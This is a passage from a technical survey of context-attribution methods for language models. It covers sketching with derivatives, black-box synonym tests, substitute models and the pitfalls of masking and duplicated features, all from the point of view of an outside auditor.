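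Testing each part of a prompt separately takes one model call per part. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that under certain conditions the number of calls needn't depend on the length of the prompt.

The method first makes removal gradual. Each token, a word or part of a word, gets a number w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed). A higher w reduces how much other tokens can attend to that token. The model's output, such as the log-probability of a given response, is then a smooth function of these numbers.

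One backward pass through the model gives the slope of this function for every token. If the function were a straight line, the slope would be enough to predict the effect of removing the token completely. Otherwise the prediction also needs the curvature. Suppose the second-order part of the function is the sum of Tᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all pairs of tokens. Removing only token i sets wᵢ to 1 and all the others to 0, so this part contributes Tᵢᵢ. The whole table of Tᵢⱼ would take far too much computation for a long prompt.

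The algorithm instead picks a random direction g and computes how every token's slope changes in that direction. After division by 2, the result for token i is

Tᵢ₁g₁ + Tᵢ₂g₂ + … + Tᵢₙgₙ.

Multiplying this by gᵢ and averaging over many random directions leaves Tᵢᵢ, because the products of gᵢ with the other random numbers average out to zero. The correlation method uses the same trick when it multiplies a feature's random value by the answer. But an auditor's probe returns one answer, while each of these calls returns a number for every token. (The actual algorithm uses complex random numbers so that the same idea also works for higher-order terms.)

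The guarantee depends on a *stability* condition. Roughly, the higher-order terms must shrink quickly, and their total size must not grow with the length of the prompt. The total squared error over all tokens is then limited as well, so only a small number of tokens can have large errors. The algorithm estimates which ones these are and tests them by actual removal. To bring all the errors down to order ε with a fixed probability of success, it needs on the order of

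√(log(1/ε)) / ε

calls. A simpler version, which computes one number per call instead of one per token, needs order log n / ε², up to smaller factors.

A matching lower bound shows that no method using the same kind of calls can improve on this order of growth. The proof takes a function with only second-order terms and chooses the Tᵢⱼ at random. After too few calls, many of the Tᵢᵢ are still partly random, so at least one estimate is likely to be too far off. The bound doesn't cover methods that inspect the model in other ways.

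For now the result is mainly theoretical. Calculating from the paper's formulas, with the constants in its proof, gives about 14,800 calls for an error parameter of 1/16 and 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore saves calls only for prompts with more than about 14,800 parts, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary pass. The constants are probably pessimistic, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

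That experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and a prompt with 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues tested the answer passage by removing it directly and applied their method to the other 11. The estimates varied less than those of the simpler version, and the higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured. Because the answer passage was always present during these measurements, the results support stability for the passages that matter little but don't show whether it holds for the answer passage, which an auditor would most want to find.

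### When responses vary and only text is available

All the methods above need probabilities, attention weights or derivatives. An outside auditor may get only text, and that text can vary between runs on the same input.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, handle this variation by comparing groups of responses. They replace one word of the prompt with a synonym, collect a number of responses to each version (40 in their sample code), and use a separate model to turn every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The effect of the change is

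E = 2A − B − C,

where A is the average distance between an original response and an altered one, B is the average distance among the original responses, and C is the average distance among the altered ones. If the synonym makes no difference, E is close to zero. To judge whether E could have arisen by chance, they shuffle the responses between the two groups hundreds of times and count how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large.

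This method works with any model that returns text, but it tests one word at a time. Testing one synonym for each of 1,000 different words in a document, with 40 responses per version, takes about 40,000 responses. Those 1,000 tests would also produce dozens of false positives at the usual 5% significance threshold. The published examples are only about a paragraph long, and in the medical example none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect.

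The word rankings also differed widely among seven models, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. Rauba and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what the models respond to. Some of the variation could be noise, since words with no effect end up in random order.

An auditor with a specific pass/fail question would probably do better to have a judge mark the responses than to use the distance E. The judge makes errors, but E changes with any difference in meaning, including differences that don't affect the decision.

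### Substitute models

Another way to deal with a closed model is to run the masked inputs on an open one. *RoPE-LIME* takes one response from the closed model and then uses an open model to compute how likely that response is under each mask. In the experiments, the closed model was GPT-4o-mini and the open one had 8 billion parameters.

Its budget of c log K masks grows slightly faster than the number of features. K increases with the number of features, and in the best settings c equaled that number for all but the shortest inputs, where it was half that number. For 11 sentences, the budget is between 21 and 30 masks, depending on the base of the logarithm, compared with 11 for leave-one-out.

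On inputs of 9 to 11 sentences, *RoPE-LIME* scored 0.46 and leave-one-out scored 0.27 on a measure of agreement with human annotations, where 1 is perfect. Some of this advantage may come from using more masks, and some from choosing the best settings on the same questions used for scoring. The annotations mark the sentences people consider necessary, which may differ from those GPT-4o-mini relied on. The small models in *AttriBoT* were good substitutes for larger ones from the same family, but there is less reason to expect this of an open model from a different developer.

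Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train their own substitute for the target model from text alone. They collect many prompts and responses from the target model and train a small network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Much of the training uses partial prompts and partial responses, so the network has to learn which sentences belong together instead of just recognising the target model's style. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the response. Once trained, this second network needs no further calls to the target model.

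In 95% of 500 test cases, the first network ranked the sentence that supported a statement above an irrelevant one on the same topic. A version trained only to recognise the overall style of the responses did so in 57%. The second network agreed less well with the results of actually removing sentences. On short biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, its top sentence was among leave-one-out's highest-scoring sentences 58% of the time. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal. It learns what usually occurs together, so it could miss an unusual dependence that a few masks would reveal.

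| Method | Access needed | Work per explained response |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a given response | 32 to 256 masks |
| AttriBoT | Probability of a given response | At most one removal per sentence or paragraph tested, often on a smaller model |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one pass, after 64,000 for training |
| Liaw and colleagues | Derivatives | Independent of prompt length, if stability holds |
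| Rauba and colleagues | Text, plus a model that compares meanings | About 40 responses for each changed word |
| *RoPE-LIME* | One response, plus an open model's probabilities | Slightly more than proportional to the number of features |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Text | No calls after training |

None of these methods works from pass/fail answers alone. Rezaee and colleagues call attribution from text alone "largely unexplored", and a pass/fail answer contains even less information than a text. The closest experiments are by Allouah and colleagues, who varied a short list of known attributes in a shopping study, and by Yuan and colleagues, who covered passages they had already identified. Neither shows how many pass/fail answers it takes to find a few unknown features among a thousand.

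ContextCite's design would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could generate a new response for each mask, mark it pass or fail, and count the masks the correlation method needs to find the sentences that the graded version identifies. With two important sentences among 98 and little noise, the theory predicts about 75 masks.

### Masks that produce unnatural text

The theory treats masking as neutral, but removing a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that introduces John, then Charlie, and then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. If a mask removes each sentence with probability one half, a quarter of masks keep the last sentence and remove the one about Charlie. This appears in the fitted weights as an interaction between the two sentences,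 even if the model would treat the two facts separately.

The model may also behave differently when half of a document's sentences are missing. Removing fewer sentences at a time reduces this problem but takes more probes, as the earlier results on sparse probes show.

Replacing a word with a synonym keeps the text readable, but it tests whether a model is sensitive to wording. Removing the word is a better test of whether the model uses the information it carries. If a legal model's advice depends on the word "defendant", replacing it with "accused" may change nothing, because the model still has the same information. The word then gets a low score, although removing it would change the advice.

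AT2 and the method of Liaw and colleagues block attention to the removed words and leave the rest of the text in place. The words on either side are therefore not joined together, but a pronoun can still lose its reference. The derivatives in Liaw and colleagues' method also describe the effect of slightly suppressing words, which no real prompt can do. Their proof uses partial suppression only to estimate the effect of complete removal, which is why the stability condition is important.

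Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few masks and checking whether the fitted weights predict their results. This check can detect strong interactions with few extra probes. It doesn't show whether the weights also apply to natural documents, because the masks set aside are as unnatural as the ones used for fitting. The auditor can test that by writing a few complete, readable documents without the suspected features and seeing whether the decision changes.

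### Features that hide one another

Leave-one-out misses a fact that appears twice in the input, as tests by Yuan and colleagues showed. The method of Liaw and colleagues computes leave-one-out scores faster, but it would correctly estimate the effect of removing each copy as close to zero, so the auditor would still miss the fact.

AttriBoT's search by paragraph can fail when the text contains two copies of the same information. If the copies are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph has little effect, so the search may discard both. If they are in the same paragraph, the search keeps that paragraph but then finds no important sentence in it.

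Random masks do better because they sometimes remove both copies. When half of the sentences are missing, each copy matters only if the other is absent, so its average effect is half of what it would be without a duplicate. Yuan and colleagues measured about a third, rather than half, with ContextCite. Every further copy halves the effect again, and the correlation method then needs about four times as many probes. With five copies, each has a sixteenth of the original effect, and the search takes roughly 250 times as many probes as it would for a single copy.

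The model's own response can also duplicate information from the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that gives a person's year of birth and then their age. ContextCite can trace the year to the document, but it may find no source for the age, because the model can calculate it from the year already in the response. An auditor who generates a new response for each mask avoids this problem, since removing the source can then change both statements.

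After finding a set of features, the auditor can reveal many hidden copies with one more probe, which removes the whole set at once. If the decision stays the same, something else in the input is enough to produce it, and the auditor can repeat the search on what remains.
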